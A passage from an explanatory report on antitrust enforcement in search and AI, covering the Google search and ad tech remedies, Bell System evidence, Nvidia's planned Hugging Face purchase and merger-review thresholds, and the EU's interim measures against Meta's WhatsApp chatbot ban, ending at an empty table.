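A default search engine is the one a phone or browser uses unless the user changes the setting. Google paid Apple, Mozilla, Android phone makers and wireless carriers a share of its advertising revenue to be the default. These payments totaled more than $26 billion in 2021, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), and Apple alone received an estimated $20 billion in 2022. Phone makers and carriers earned the highest percentage only if Google was the sole search engine on the device, so nearly all of them chose that option.

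About half of all American searches went through defaults set by these contracts. Another 20 percent went through copies of Google's Chrome browser that users had downloaded. Rivals could compete for the remaining 30 percent or so.

Losing those searches also made rivals worse at search. An engine learns from what people type and click. If most people who enter the same words skip the first result and choose the third, the engine can move the third one up. Every engine gets enough examples of common queries, but small engines get too few of rare, local and very recent ones. Someone who types "US Open" probably wants golf in June and tennis in September, and an engine with few users takes longer to detect the change. Google also uses data on queries and clicks to decide which web pages to visit and how often.

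Better search results attract more users, who bring more data and advertising revenue, and Google spent part of that revenue on further deals to make its search engine the default. It also raised the price of its text ads, often by 5 to 15 percent at a time, and kept each increase small enough that advertisers could mistake it for normal auction fluctuations. Its advertising revenue grew from nearly $47 billion in 2014 to over $146 billion in 2021.

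Two rivals' experience suggests that better technology alone could not break this cycle. Neeva, a start-up that built its search engine on AI, left the market because it couldn't get enough distribution. Microsoft put AI into Bing and believed it had closed the quality gap with Google on desktop, but no new distributor made Bing its default. Google's share of searches rose from 80 percent in 2009 to 89 percent in 2020, and its share on mobile reached almost 95 percent.

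### The same method in AI assistants

AI assistants also need distribution, because a phone maker decides which assistant opens when the owner says a wake word or presses a button. By the remedies trial, Google had distribution or promotion agreements for its Gemini app with Samsung, Motorola and Lenovo. Perplexity, a start-up with a chatbot that cites its sources, had persuaded Motorola to install its app on new phones, but not to put it on the home screen or let users open it with a wake word. If Google could make its search payments conditional on an exclusive place for Gemini, a phone maker would risk losing those payments if it installed a rival assistant.

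Google also controls search results that chatbots need. Many chatbots look up search results before answering, a technique called grounding, which keeps answers current and reduces errors. OpenAI asked Google for a partnership to ground ChatGPT, but Google declined, although it provides search results to Meta for this purpose.

Google was far behind in this market at the time of the trial. By its own estimate, people sent ChatGPT 1.2 billion queries a day in March 2025 and Gemini about 140 million. The judgment's AI provisions are therefore preventive, and they bind only Google. OpenAI already shares revenue with Apple for the integration of ChatGPT into Apple's devices. If OpenAI bought exclusive positions, the government would need to bring a new case.

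### What Google may no longer do

Mehta chose behavioural remedies. They last six years, between the three that Google wanted and the ten that the government and states proposed. Under the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025), Google may not do the following on devices sold in the United States:

- license its app store, or any other app, on condition that the phone maker also installs Google Search, Chrome, Google Assistant or one of Google's generative AI products
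- pay phone makers and carriers, or license apps to them, on condition that they keep out rival search engines, browsers or AI products
- make payment for one product or device depend on the placement of another
- sign distribution deals for these products that last longer than a year

Google can still pay to be the default search engine, and Apple can still choose it everywhere. But Apple can also use a different engine on its computers than on its phones, or in private browsing mode, without losing Google's payments for the other placements. Rivals get a new chance to become the default every year. Google had offered annual terms only to browser developers, and Mehta extended them to phone makers and carriers because the length of the old contracts had helped keep rivals out.

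### What Google must share, and with whom

The judgment requires Google to give rivals two sets of data at marginal cost (the extra cost of supplying them). One describes Google's index, its catalogue of the web. For each page in the index, rivals receive the address, when Google first found and last visited it, a spam score and a few other details. They don't receive the ranking, so the list mainly helps them decide which pages to visit themselves.

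The other set contains the user data behind two systems called GLUE and RankEmbed. Google must hand over this data at least twice during the six years, after the government has decided how to protect users' privacy. Google keeps its algorithms, its ranking signals and its trained language models.

Rivals can also license search results directly (syndication). For five years Google must send them its ordinary web results, along with maps, images and similar features, on terms at least as good as those its existing customers get. In the first year a rival may use this service for at most 40 percent of its American queries. The cap then falls, because Mehta wants rivals to build their own search technology. Google must also supply search ads for five years and disclose important changes to its ad auctions.

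Only a "qualified competitor" can use these rights. To qualify, a company has to meet data security standards, accept audits, pose no risk to national security and show that it plans to invest and compete. The government's definition covered companies that compete in the search market, which might have excluded OpenAI, Anthropic and Perplexity. Mehta added companies that offer generative AI products and plan to compete with search engines.

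Google objected that chatbots were not part of the markets it had monopolised. Mehta relied on the Microsoft case, in which a court had extended remedies for PC software to servers because servers were becoming the next threat to Windows. He reasoned that chatbots answer many of the questions people used to type into Google.

The results licence covers only queries from human users in the United States and excludes "synthetic queries". An AI assistant that turns one question into a dozen searches of its own may therefore get less from the licence than an ordinary search engine does.

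### Why Mehta refused to order a sale of Chrome

The government wanted Google to sell Chrome. It also wanted the court to order the sale of Android, the mobile operating system, if competition had not increased substantially after five years, unless Google could show that Android wasn't the reason. Both sales would have been structural remedies. Since 2001, when it overturned an order to split Microsoft, the D.C. Circuit has required courts to find a particularly clear causal link between the illegal conduct and the monopoly before imposing such remedies.

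Mehta didn't find one. The contracts had contributed significantly to Google's dominance, but so had good engineering, investment and a strong brand. He acknowledged that some of Google's quality came from the extra data the contracts had brought in. The test is hard to meet in any market where size improves the product, because years of illegal conduct can leave a company with what looks like a better product.

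His other objections to the sale were more practical. Google had not used its ownership of Chrome to commit the violation, and over 80 percent of Chrome's users live outside the United States. Chrome depends on Google for account sign-in, data storage and security, so it might become a much worse browser under a new owner. The benefit also looked modest, since the government's own economist expected a sale to move only about 7 percent of the market to rivals.

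He turned down several smaller proposals as well.

| Proposal | Mehta's reason for refusing |
|---|---|
| Screens that ask users to choose a search engine | Courts should avoid dictating product design, and nobody had shown that such screens increase competition |
| Detailed query data for advertisers | No proof that it would increase competition in search ads |
| More choice for website publishers over how Google uses their content | No connection with the illegal contracts |
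| Reports to the government on Google's investments | No connection with the illegal contracts |
| A nationwide public education campaign | A poor fit with the violation, and too vague |
| Bans on retaliation and on evading the judgment | Too vague to enforce |
| A ban on favouring Google's own products | No basis in law or in the facts |

### Why Google may keep paying

The proposed ban on default payments was harder to decide. Mehta agreed that a ban could open the market and that continued payments might weaken his other remedies. The government's economist estimated that a ban could move up to 31 percent of searches to rivals, but Mehta found that figure too speculative.

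The judge refused to ban Google's payments for default placement mainly because a ban might hurt the companies that receive them. If those companies kept Google as the default without payment, Google would save tens of billions of dollars and lose few users. If they switched, many users would go back to Google on their own, and other search engines would pay the companies less than Google does. Mozilla said losing the payments could put its Firefox browser out of business. Samsung and Motorola warned that they would have less to invest, and Samsung said its phones might cost more.

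Much of this testimony came from companies that depend partly on Google's payments and had good reason to predict the worst. But economists on both sides agreed that payments would probably fall at first. Mehta also cited a study by the economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues, who modelled what would happen if Bing became the default in desktop browsers. In their model, Google's share fell significantly, but consumers were worse off overall because many people who preferred Google never got round to switching back.

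AI gave Mehta another reason for caution. During the first trial, investors had thought it hopeless to invest in internet search. Two years later they were putting hundreds of billions of dollars into companies whose chatbots might replace search, so Mehta found it "more palatable" to let Google keep paying. He hoped these companies could outbid Google if they built something better, and said he would reconsider banning the payments if competition did not return.

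Mehta's own findings only partly supported this hope. An Apple executive testified that Google searches in the Safari browser had fallen for the first time in 22 years, probably because of chatbots. But Google had also added AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, to its results, and these had increased its American searches by 1.5 to 2 percent. No rival search engine had taken market share from Google. Mehta compared predicting the market's future to gazing into a crystal ball, which he called "not exactly a judge's forte".

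### The dispute over implementation

The remedies took effect on 3 February 2026. More than three months later, no rival had received any data, according to MacRumors' *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Says Apple Chose Its Search Engine* (2026). The five-member technical committee that Mehta set up to help enforce the judgment had not yet settled the licence terms, the privacy safeguards or the criteria for qualified competitors.

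In October 2026 Google complained to the court that the Justice Department and the states were demanding unreasonable measures that went beyond the remedies order, as Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes* reported. The judgment left room for such a dispute because it did not specify how often Google must share user data, how fast the 40 percent cap falls or which auction changes Google must disclose. Each of these decisions gives Google another chance to object. A sale of Chrome would have raised difficult questions too, but most of them would have ended with the sale.

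### The ad tech case

In September 2026 a second court refused to break up Google, in a case about the tools that place ads on other companies' websites. A publisher such as a newspaper uses an ad server to manage its advertising space, and an exchange auctions that space to advertisers. Google owns a leading ad server, DFP, and a leading exchange, AdX. In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema in Virginia ruled that Google had illegally tied the two by making publishers who needed the exchange use the server too.

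The government asked Brinkema to order the sale of both products. *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech* (Montoya, 2026) describes her reasons for refusing. She considered a break-up too complex and thought that data sharing and compulsory connections with rival products would achieve the same result. She also faulted the government for not having a buyer ready, although interested companies had testified that they couldn't commit before examining the business. Finally, she thought AI might "threaten the stability and growth" of advertising on the open web, even though it had made less headway in that market than in search.

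Google must now connect its ad server and its exchange, AdX, with Prebid, an open-source bidding system, and send real-time bids from AdX to other ad servers. It also must not favour its own exchange when it bids for advertisers. The Department of Justice (2026) called the result a significant victory and pointed out that Google had made many of these concessions only under pressure from the trial. Montoya is less impressed, because the order lasts six years, not the fifteen the government sought, and does not cover DV360, Google's buying tool for large advertisers.

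The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have failed in all three attempts to break up large technology companies, according to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*. Trials against Amazon and Apple are still to come.

### Too weak, or already too much?

Vaheesan (2026), in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, accuses both judges of finding that Google broke the law and then letting it keep the means it used to do so. Vaheesan works for the Open Markets Institute, which filed briefs supporting the government in both cases. He doubts that Apple, Samsung and Verizon need protection from losing Google's money. In their appeal, the states make the related argument that without a payment ban, Google remains "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct" (quoted in Law360, *States Ask DC Circ.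 To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*).

In its appeal, the Department of Justice argues that Mehta weighed the side effects of a payment ban without first deciding whether the ban was necessary. It relies on a 1961 case against the chemical company du Pont, in which the Supreme Court held that if only a drastic remedy will restore competition, a court can't refuse it because of economic hardship. Mehta relied on other cases that tell judges to consider harm to third parties and the public. If the appeals court agrees with the government, it could send the question back to him, which would prolong the case.

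Google wants the court to throw out the whole ruling. It says it won "fair and square" and that Apple and Mozilla "sensibly chose" the engine that served their users best (MediaPost, *Google Petitions Appeals Court To Scrap Search Monopoly Verdict*). In its October reply, it added that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws" (MediaPost, *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict*, 2026). Google has good evidence on quality, including the Apple executive's testimony that Google was still the best choice for Apple's customers. But a company that wins on quality alone has little need to pay for exclusivity, and part of Google's lead in quality came from searches that the contracts had secured. Google also objects to the data sharing and to the inclusion of AI products, so the appeal could remove the AI provisions even if the rest survives.

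### Do stronger remedies work? Evidence from the Bell System

The best evidence on what tougher remedies can achieve comes from the Bell System, the telephone monopoly owned by AT&T. Bell ran most of the American telephone network, made its own equipment through its subsidiary Western Electric, and did research at Bell Labs. The government sued in 1949 to separate Western Electric from the rest of Bell. In a 1956 settlement, Bell kept Western Electric but agreed to license all its existing patents free of charge and to stay out of most other industries.

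Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, measured how much other companies built on the 7,820 patents. Patents cite the earlier inventions they build on, so more citations from other companies suggest more follow-on innovation. They compared each Bell patent with other companies' patents that were the same age, in the same field, and cited equally often before the lawsuit. In the first five years, citations to Bell's patents rose by about 17 percent relative to the comparison group. Young and small companies accounted for most of the increase.

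All of it came from outside telecommunications, and the researchers found no effect within the industry. Bell still bought its equipment from Western Electric, so a newcomer could use Bell's technology to build a better telephone switch but had hardly anyone to sell it to. Free access to a monopolist's technology helped only where the monopolist couldn't keep newcomers from reaching customers.

Google's duty to share data resembles the 1956 decree, because rivals get an input while Google can still pay for access to customers. By analogy, the duty may do little for other search engines and more for AI assistants, which can reach people through their own apps. Allcott and colleagues' estimates also suggest a small benefit for search engines. Google's data on rare queries would raise the share of Bing searches that lead to a click from 23.5 to 24.8 percent, and Bing's market share by only about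 one percentage point. However, their study covers desktop computers, and Mehta thought the data might help Bing more on phones, where Bing is much weaker.

The comparison with Bell's patents has limits. A patent discloses an invention permanently, whereas search data go out of date. Anyone could use Bell's patents for any purpose, and the benefits came from other industries. The licence for Google's data allows only search, search advertising and generative AI, which rules out most unexpected uses.

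The government sued AT&T again in 1974 and this time obtained a break-up. In 1984 the local telephone companies became independent and could buy equipment from any supplier, which gave companies outside the Bell System a way to reach customers. Watzinger and Schnitzer (2022), in *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation*, found that American inventors then patented about a fifth more in telecommunications, mainly because of those outside companies. Digital switching and fibre optics were spreading at the same time, which makes it harder to say how much of the increase the break-up caused. Monika Schnitzer, who co-wrote both studies, also signed the *Brief of Economists and Legal & Technology Scholars as Amici Curiae* (2026), which supports the government in the Google appeal.

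The Bell evidence supports the government more on payments than on Chrome. A payment ban would also have given rivals access to customers, without splitting up a product. Bell's local companies already had their own networks, staff and customers before 1984, whereas Chrome runs on Google's infrastructure.

### Six years in court

| Step in the search case | Date | Time since the complaint |
|---|---|---|
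| Complaint | October 2020 | |
| Start of the first trial | September 2023 | 2 years 11 months |
| Ruling that Google broke the law | August 2024 | 3 years 9 months |
| Decision on remedies | September 2025 | 4 years 10 months |
| Remedies take effect | February 2026 | 5 years 3 months |
| Still no data shared with rivals | May 2026 | 5 years 7 months |
| Remedies expire | February 2032 | 11 years 3 months |

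Antitrust cases have long been this slow. The first Bell case took seven years to settle, and the second took nine years from complaint to break-up. Telephone equipment lasted for decades, but according to the OECD, a leading AI model stays at the frontier for only a few months. At the rate Goldstein and Salib cite, the cost of training a model to a given level would have fallen by a factor of about 240 between the complaint against Google and the day the remedies took effect.

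The delay also affected the evidence. At the first trial, ten months after the release of ChatGPT, no witness described generative AI as a near-term threat to search engines, but the first witness at the remedies trial in 2025 did. Mehta had to design remedies for a market that had changed since he ruled on the violation, and those remedies will apply until 2032.

The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, concludes in *Google avoids court-ordered breakup as AI revitalizes competition* that antitrust has limited use in markets that change this fast. That conclusion depends on AI weakening Google, but Google has since had the top-ranked model. If AI strengthens a dominant company, the slowness of antitrust cases is a reason for authorities to act earlier, for example through rules set in advance.

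## Nvidia and Hugging Face: merger control in the AI supply chain

Merger control can avoid the long delays of the Google cases, but only if an authority has the right to review a deal and can predict what the buyer will do afterwards. Both conditions are uncertain in the case of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, and Hugging Face, the main website where developers share open AI models.

### What Nvidia is buying

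Nvidia announced on 3 September 2026 that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. About $11.9 billion of this goes to shareholders, and up to $1 billion is meant to keep employees from leaving (方, 2026, *輝達百億美元併購Hugging Face 美國司法部審查影響AI競爭*). Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027.

A university lab that has trained a model can upload its parameters to Hugging Face for others to use. A company that needs a model to read invoices can compare candidates there, download one, adapt it and run it on its own or rented machines. According to Nvidia, more than 18 million people use the site to share over 3 million models and 500,000 datasets.

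Much of what Hugging Face offers is free, so it earns little for a company of its importance. Estrada (2026) puts its revenue at roughly $150 million a year, so the purchase price is about 86 times revenue. Nvidia is mainly buying a position between the people who make models and the people who run them. Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) describes the purchase as part of a push from chips into the software and tools that AI developers depend on.

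Nvidia promises that Hugging Face will stay open to every model builder, cloud provider and chip maker, and that nobody will need Nvidia's chips to use it.

### How the platform could work against rival chip makers

To assess the risk of foreclosure, competition authorities usually ask whether the merged company could shut out rivals, whether it would profit from doing so, and whether customers would suffer. Nvidia could do harm without banning anyone from the site. A chip needs software that turns a model's calculations into instructions it can carry out, and Nvidia's own software platform, CUDA, works only with Nvidia's chips. Hugging Face maintains software libraries that help the same model run on chips from different makers. Foreclosure might then proceed as follows:

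1. Hugging Face prepares popular new models for Nvidia's chips by the day of their release, while support for AMD's or Intel's chips comes weeks later.
2. The site offers a service running on Nvidia chips as the default way to use a model, and puts the alternatives further down the page.
3. Developers find that new models run more slowly or less reliably on other chips, and advise their employers to buy Nvidia's.
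4. Rival chip makers sell less and have less money to improve their own software, so the gap widens.

Nvidia might also use activity on the site to learn which models are gaining users and which customers are trying other hardware. It has published more than 500 models there and could give them better placement than competing ones.

The lost revenue would hardly deter Nvidia. Suppose it drove away all of Hugging Face's paying customers and lost $150 million a year. If Nvidia keeps 70 cents of each extra dollar of chip sales as profit (a figure assumed for illustration), additional sales of $214 million would make up for the loss. That is about 0.03 percent of the $660 billion that the five largest American technology companies were expected to invest in 2026. To recover the purchase price, Nvidia would need $18.5 billion in extra sales, or just under 3 percent of that investment.

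A stronger deterrent is that users could leave. Open-weight models are files that anyone can copy to another site, though people would also have to move their tools and links and change their habits. Nvidia also benefits when open models thrive, because the companies that run them need chips, whereas Google and Amazon design some of their own. Nvidia would therefore lose a lot by ruining the site, but much less by changing it slightly to favour itself.

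The promise of neutrality doesn't clearly rule out such a tilt. Nvidia says Hugging Face will keep supporting other companies' chips, but not that it will support them as early or as well as Nvidia's. The announcement also doesn't specify how long the promise lasts or who will enforce it. MLex's *Nvidia's Hugging Face openness pledge identifies US, EU antitrust fault line* predicts that the promise will become the central issue in the reviews.

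An authority could make the promise binding as a condition of approval, but someone would then have to check whether Hugging Face fixes faults on AMD's chips as quickly as on Nvidia's, and whether any delay was deliberate. Even when one level is open, a company can also control the next. Brookings (2026) points out that the large internet companies grew on open standards and then built closed systems on top of them.

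### The case for the deal

Nvidia says its engineers and infrastructure can make Hugging Face more reliable, improve its safety and help users evaluate and run models. This is plausible because Hugging Face is a small company that hosts millions of models. Nvidia is already the largest contributor of open models and data to the site. If better hosting makes open models easier to use, more companies can avoid paying for closed ones, which would increase competition among developers.

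Competition authorities generally count such benefits only if the companies couldn't achieve them without merging. Nvidia has contributed to Hugging Face for years without owning it, and it wasn't the only possible buyer. Salesforce, a business software company, reportedly wanted to buy it too (SiliconANGLE, *Nvidia confirms $12.9B acquisition of AI hosting platform Hugging Face*, 2026). Three of Nvidia's rivals, AMD, Intel and Qualcomm, invested in Hugging Face's latest funding round and will receive part of the purchase price. This gives them a reason not to complain, even if they expect the deal to hurt them later.

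The argument also concerns Europe because Hugging Face has French founders and about half its staff work in Paris, as Euronews' *Could NVIDIA's purchase of Hugging Face boost the EU's AI sovereignty?* (2026) reported. An opinion piece in Brussels Report argues that the deal serves Europe's interests as long as the site stays neutral, since Europeans can then choose their own models, clouds and hardware. But ten civil society organisations warn European competition authorities, in a letter quoted by Bologa (2026) in *AI Antitrust*, that Europe could replace its dependence on foreign models with dependence on Nvidia's chips.

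### The inquiries in Washington and Europe

The US Justice Department is asking whether buying Hugging Face would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and use it against rivals. Reuters reported this on 28 October, according to *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026). CNBC separately confirmed that there was an inquiry, according to *Reuters Says DOJ Asks How Nvidia-Hugging Face Deal Could Affect AI Rivals* (EconoTimes, 2026). A broader investigation of Nvidia that began under President Biden is also under way.

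According to 鲍's *报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事*, that investigation also covers the earlier purchases of two software companies, SchedMD and Run:ai. SchedMD makes software that schedules work on supercomputers, and Run:ai makes software that helps customers get more out of their AI chips. Officials are also looking into whether Nvidia offered customers larger allocations of scarce chips if they also bought its networking equipment and other processors. Proof would strengthen the case against the Hugging Face deal, because it would show that Nvidia had already used its position in one market to gain sales in another. Nothing has been proven so far, and the inquiry may not lead to a lawsuit.

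The next formal step would be a "second request" for detailed information. The companies could not then complete a deal until they had answered the request and the department had had time to review their answers. 方 reported that no such request was public by 29 October, and on 1 December Bologa still described the department as inquiring.

No European authority had publicly opened a formal review of the deal by early December. Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition chief, says her officials are examining every layer of AI, from energy and cloud computing to applications (Digital Watch, *EU competition regulators expand scrutiny across the entire AI ecosystem*). In July, France's competition authority said its separate antitrust case against Nvidia was almost complete (Stanciuc, 2026, *France’s antitrust probe into Nvidia is nearing its end, regulator says*).

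### How a $13 billion deal can be too small to review

The European Commission normally reviews a merger only if at least two of the companies each have turnover of more than €250 million in the EU. Hugging Face's worldwide turnover is below that, so the deal does not meet the test, regardless of Nvidia's size or the price.

Turnover thresholds let companies tell immediately from last year's sales whether they have to file. But turnover measures past business, and a buyer of an AI start-up usually pays for the start-up's potential. A platform that gives most of its services away can be indispensable to an industry and still have low sales.

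Whether a deal must be reported to US regulators depends mainly on its value, so the law covers expensive purchases of companies with little revenue but not cheap purchases. The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) cites an earlier study that found Google, Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Microsoft completed 616 acquisitions over about a decade without having to report them. Of these, 94 exceeded the size threshold but were exempt or didn't meet other reporting criteria.

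European authorities have found several ways around the turnover test. The law firms Norton Rose Fulbright and Weil describe the main ones.

| Route | When it applies | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold based on the price, as in Germany and Austria | The price is high and the target does enough business in the country | Few countries have one |
| National "call-in" power | The authority sees a risk to competition in a deal below its thresholds | Companies can't be sure in advance whether they will face a review |
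| Referral to the European Commission | A national authority asks the Commission to take over a case | Its use after a call-in is before the EU's General Court |
| Antitrust case after the purchase | A dominant company harms competition by buying a rival or supplier | The authority may have to undo a completed merger |

At least eight EU countries had call-in powers by early 2025. France, where much of Hugging Face's staff works, was then only consulting on whether to introduce them.

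### The Run:ai case

Nvidia bought Run:ai, an Israeli start-up, for a reported $700 million, according to Verdict. Run:ai's revenue was negligible, so the deal met neither the EU's thresholds nor Italy's. The Italian competition authority called the deal in for review anyway. Italian law allows this if a deal poses a concrete risk to competition and either meets one of two national turnover thresholds or involves companies with combined worldwide turnover of at least €5 billion. Italy then referred the case to the European Commission, which accepted it on 31 October 2024.

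Nvidia's planned purchase of Run:ai raised a worry similar to the one about Hugging Face. In *Open Markets Urges European Commission to Investigate Nvidia’s Planned Acquisition of Run:ai*, the Open Markets Institute warned that Nvidia could tie Run:ai's software to its own chips and deny it to other chip makers. It also urged the Commission not to rely on Nvidia's promise to keep the software open source. But the Commission approved the purchase without conditions in December 2024, finding no competition concerns, according to EU Reporter. The approval is some evidence against the theory of harm, although a tool for managing chips reaches far fewer people than Hugging Face does.

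Nvidia sued three weeks later, even though it had won approval, to challenge the Commission's right to review such deals. The dispute goes back to Illumina, which makes gene-sequencing machines, and its purchase of the cancer-test company Grail. The Commission had agreed to review that deal at the request of national authorities that had no power to review it themselves. In September 2024 the European Court of Justice ruled that the Commission may not accept such requests. The court didn't decide whether the Commission may accept a request from a national authority whose power comes from a discretionary call-in rule, as Italy's did.

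According to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Action brought on 10 January 2025* (2025), Nvidia argues that referrals based on "loosely defined" call-in powers are incompatible with the EU's merger law and leave companies without legal certainty. It also argues that Italy sent its request too late. Which argument succeeds matters for Hugging Face, because a win on the first would take this route away from the Commission until legislators changed the law. If Nvidia won only on timing, authorities could keep using call-ins but would have to move faster.

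Even then, a country with a price threshold might be able to refer the Hugging Face deal, because its competition authority would have ordinary jurisdiction over it. Germany's threshold is €400 million, far below what Nvidia is paying, but Hugging Face would also need to do substantial business in Germany.

At a hearing in March 2026, EU judges asked why Nvidia hadn't contested the call-in before Italian courts (Boyce, 2026, *Nvidia quizzed by EU judges on why it didn’t appeal Italian call-in*). As of early December 2026, the General Court was due to rule on 16 December. The losing side can appeal to the Court of Justice, possibly after the Hugging Face deal has closed.

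### Influence without a merger

In December 2025, Nvidia licensed technology from Groq, a start-up whose chips run trained AI models using less energy than Nvidia's, and hired Groq's chief executive, president and many other key employees. The $20 billion deal was Nvidia's largest, but it was formally not an acquisition. Groq remained a separate company, and the licence is non-exclusive, so others can also license the technology.

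A deal that combines a non-exclusive licence with job offers generally falls outside American merger filing rules, which cover purchases of shares and assets. An exclusive licence can count as an asset. *Warren, Blumenthal Question Whether NVIDIA’s $20 Billion Groq Deal is Attempt to* (2026), from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, calls such a deal a "reverse acquihire". The two senators argue that a Groq licence is worth much less to other companies now that Groq's best engineers work for Nvidia. They also cite reports that OpenAI had been considering Groq's chips, but that the talks ended after the deal was announced and OpenAI bought more chips from Nvidia.

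The Justice Department has been examining whether Nvidia chose this structure to avoid a merger review, according to Stan. The department can still challenge the deal, because the antitrust laws apply whether or not a company had to file. But without a filing, it has no waiting period to investigate before the staff move, and a court cannot easily send engineers back to their old employer.

Other large companies have made similar deals. A letter from Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal cites Meta's $14.3 billion deal with Scale AI, a supplier of training data, and Google's $2.4 billion deal with Windsurf, which made coding software. Seven European authorities asked the Commission to review an early example, Microsoft's deal with Inflection, but withdrew their requests after the Illumina judgment.

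Cloud companies have gained influence over AI developers by investing in them. The FTC studied three such partnerships, using its power to demand internal documents. By its count, Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, Amazon $8 billion in Anthropic, and Google $2.55 billion in Anthropic. Its January 2025 report found that the investors had received large stakes or shares of revenue, and in some cases rights to be consulted or to receive exclusive treatment.

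Much of the money flows back to the investor. Anthropic had agreed to spend at least $4 billion on Amazon's cloud even before Amazon's most recent investment of $4 billion. The FTC's staff call this circular spending and note that it reduces the investor's risk. One cloud company wrote in an internal document that it could resell the data-centre capacity or use it for itself if its partner ran out of money. At least one developer also had to offer its models on its partner's cloud as soon as it offered them directly to customers.

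The staff saw three possible harms. Other developers might find it harder to get computing power and engineers, the partners might find it costly to change cloud providers, and the investors could use confidential information about models and customers to build competing products. The five commissioners voted unanimously to publish the report, but two objected to this part. Ferguson (2025) called it speculation in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* and advised readers to skip it or read it "with tremendous skepticism". He had a point, because the staff had studied only three partnerships and said they hadn't analysed the effect on competition. OpenAI also later obtained looser terms from Microsoft, which shows that this kind of dependence can fade. Still, Ferguson agreed that the FTC must stop large technology companies from controlling AI developers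 in order to weaken a competitive threat, and an authority would need to look for the contract terms described in the report.

### Would a downturn help the strongest companies?

In *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, Wheeler (2026) warns that a crash in AI investment, like those of the railway age, could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first.

The argument rests on independent developers' need for outside capital. The giants, by contrast, have paid for much of their AI spending out of profits (Fortune, 2026). If investors withdrew, an independent developer might sell itself to a giant, or let one hire its staff and license its models.

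Past crashes also benefited newcomers, who could use the infrastructure left behind. Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* doubts that this would happen with AI, since the surviving cloud companies could keep most of the gains. It suggests that open-weight models might serve the same purpose as the abandoned infrastructure, because people could keep using them after their developers failed. Many of those models are on Hugging Face, so who owns it would matter even more after a crash.

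Share prices fell sharply in autumn 2026. The Nasdaq Composite, an American index with many technology companies, lost 5.5 percent on 5 November and ended about 12 percent below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months...* (November 2026). An index of chip makers lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month...* (December 2026).

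These falls are too small and too recent to confirm Wheeler's prediction. They have also hurt potential buyers, since chip makers lost more than the wider market. The giants may be less safe than the argument assumes. The largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026, according to Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (November 2026), so they no longer rely on profits alone. Dominant companies also evidently don't need a crash to absorb smaller ones, since Nvidia made its deals with Groq and Hugging Face before the fall, at prices that nobody pays for a company in distress.

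A deeper crash would make such deals harder to stop. American courts can allow an otherwise unlawful merger if the target is about to fail and no other available buyer would harm competition less. Falling prices would also push more deals below the thresholds for merger review. A start-up worth €1 billion in the boom and €300 million after a crash would fall below Germany's price threshold, even if its technology and importance to competitors hadn't changed.

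## WhatsApp and rival chatbots: acting before a market is lost

Merger control does not apply when a company strengthens its position by rewriting its own terms of service. On 15 October 2025 Meta, which owns WhatsApp, announced terms that banned general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT from the app but allowed its own assistant, Meta AI, to stay. Competition authorities in Italy, Brazil, Türkiye and the EU responded with interim measures, which are temporary orders that apply during an investigation. In most of Europe, rivals regained free access within seven months of the announcement.

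### How the chatbots lost access and got it back

Companies connect their computer systems to WhatsApp through an interface called the WhatsApp Business API. An airline can use it to send boarding passes and answer passengers' questions. Chatbot developers used it to let people message an assistant without installing another app. The new terms excluded companies whose main service on WhatsApp was an AI assistant, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Italian Competition Authority Imposes Interim Measures*. The airline could still use AI to answer its own customers.

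Italy acted first because it was already investigating Meta for giving Meta AI a prominent place inside WhatsApp. On 24 December 2025 it ordered Meta to suspend the new terms in Italy, according to the Italian Competition Authority's *A576* (2025). The European Commission had opened its own case on 4 December, covering the rest of the European Economic Area (EEA), which is the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway.

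The ban took full effect in those countries on 15 January 2026. Dataconomy reported that OpenAI, Perplexity and Microsoft told users their WhatsApp chatbots would stop working and directed them to apps and websites. The Commission sent Meta formal objections on 9 February. On 4 March Meta offered to readmit rivals for a fee, initially for 12 months (Çıtak, 2026, *Meta allows rival AI chatbots on WhatsApp in Europe for a fee*).

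Meta had already introduced such a fee in Italy, at about €0.0572 for each AI-generated reply (Digital Watch, *Italy becomes test case for WhatsApp AI chatbot monetisation*). If an assistant splits one answer into three messages, Meta charges three times. A user who receives ten replies a day costs the developer about €17 a month, on top of the cost of running the model. Few developers of free chatbots could afford that.

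In April the Commission took the preliminary view that the fee had the same effect as the ban, and it extended its case to Italy (European Commission, *Commission sends Meta fresh charge sheet on possible interim measures*). Meta offered a month of free access in May, according to Morningstar's *Meta Gets EU Antitrust Order to Open WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots*. On 9 June the Commission ordered Meta to restore the conditions that applied before 15 October 2025, including free access, within five working days. The order lasts until the investigation ends, or until June 2029 at the latest.

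So rivals already had free access when the order came, probably because Meta had expected the order. It turned Meta's temporary offer into a duty. Two days later, the start-up Poke said its assistant would return to WhatsApp in Europe, as Ferrari and Crofts reported in *Poke available again on WhatsApp in Europe after EU action* (2026).

Meta's *New pricing policy for AI Providers leveraging the WhatsApp Business Platform* lists the terms in each country as of 15 October 2026.

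| Users in | First interim measure | Access for rival chatbots |
|---|---|---|
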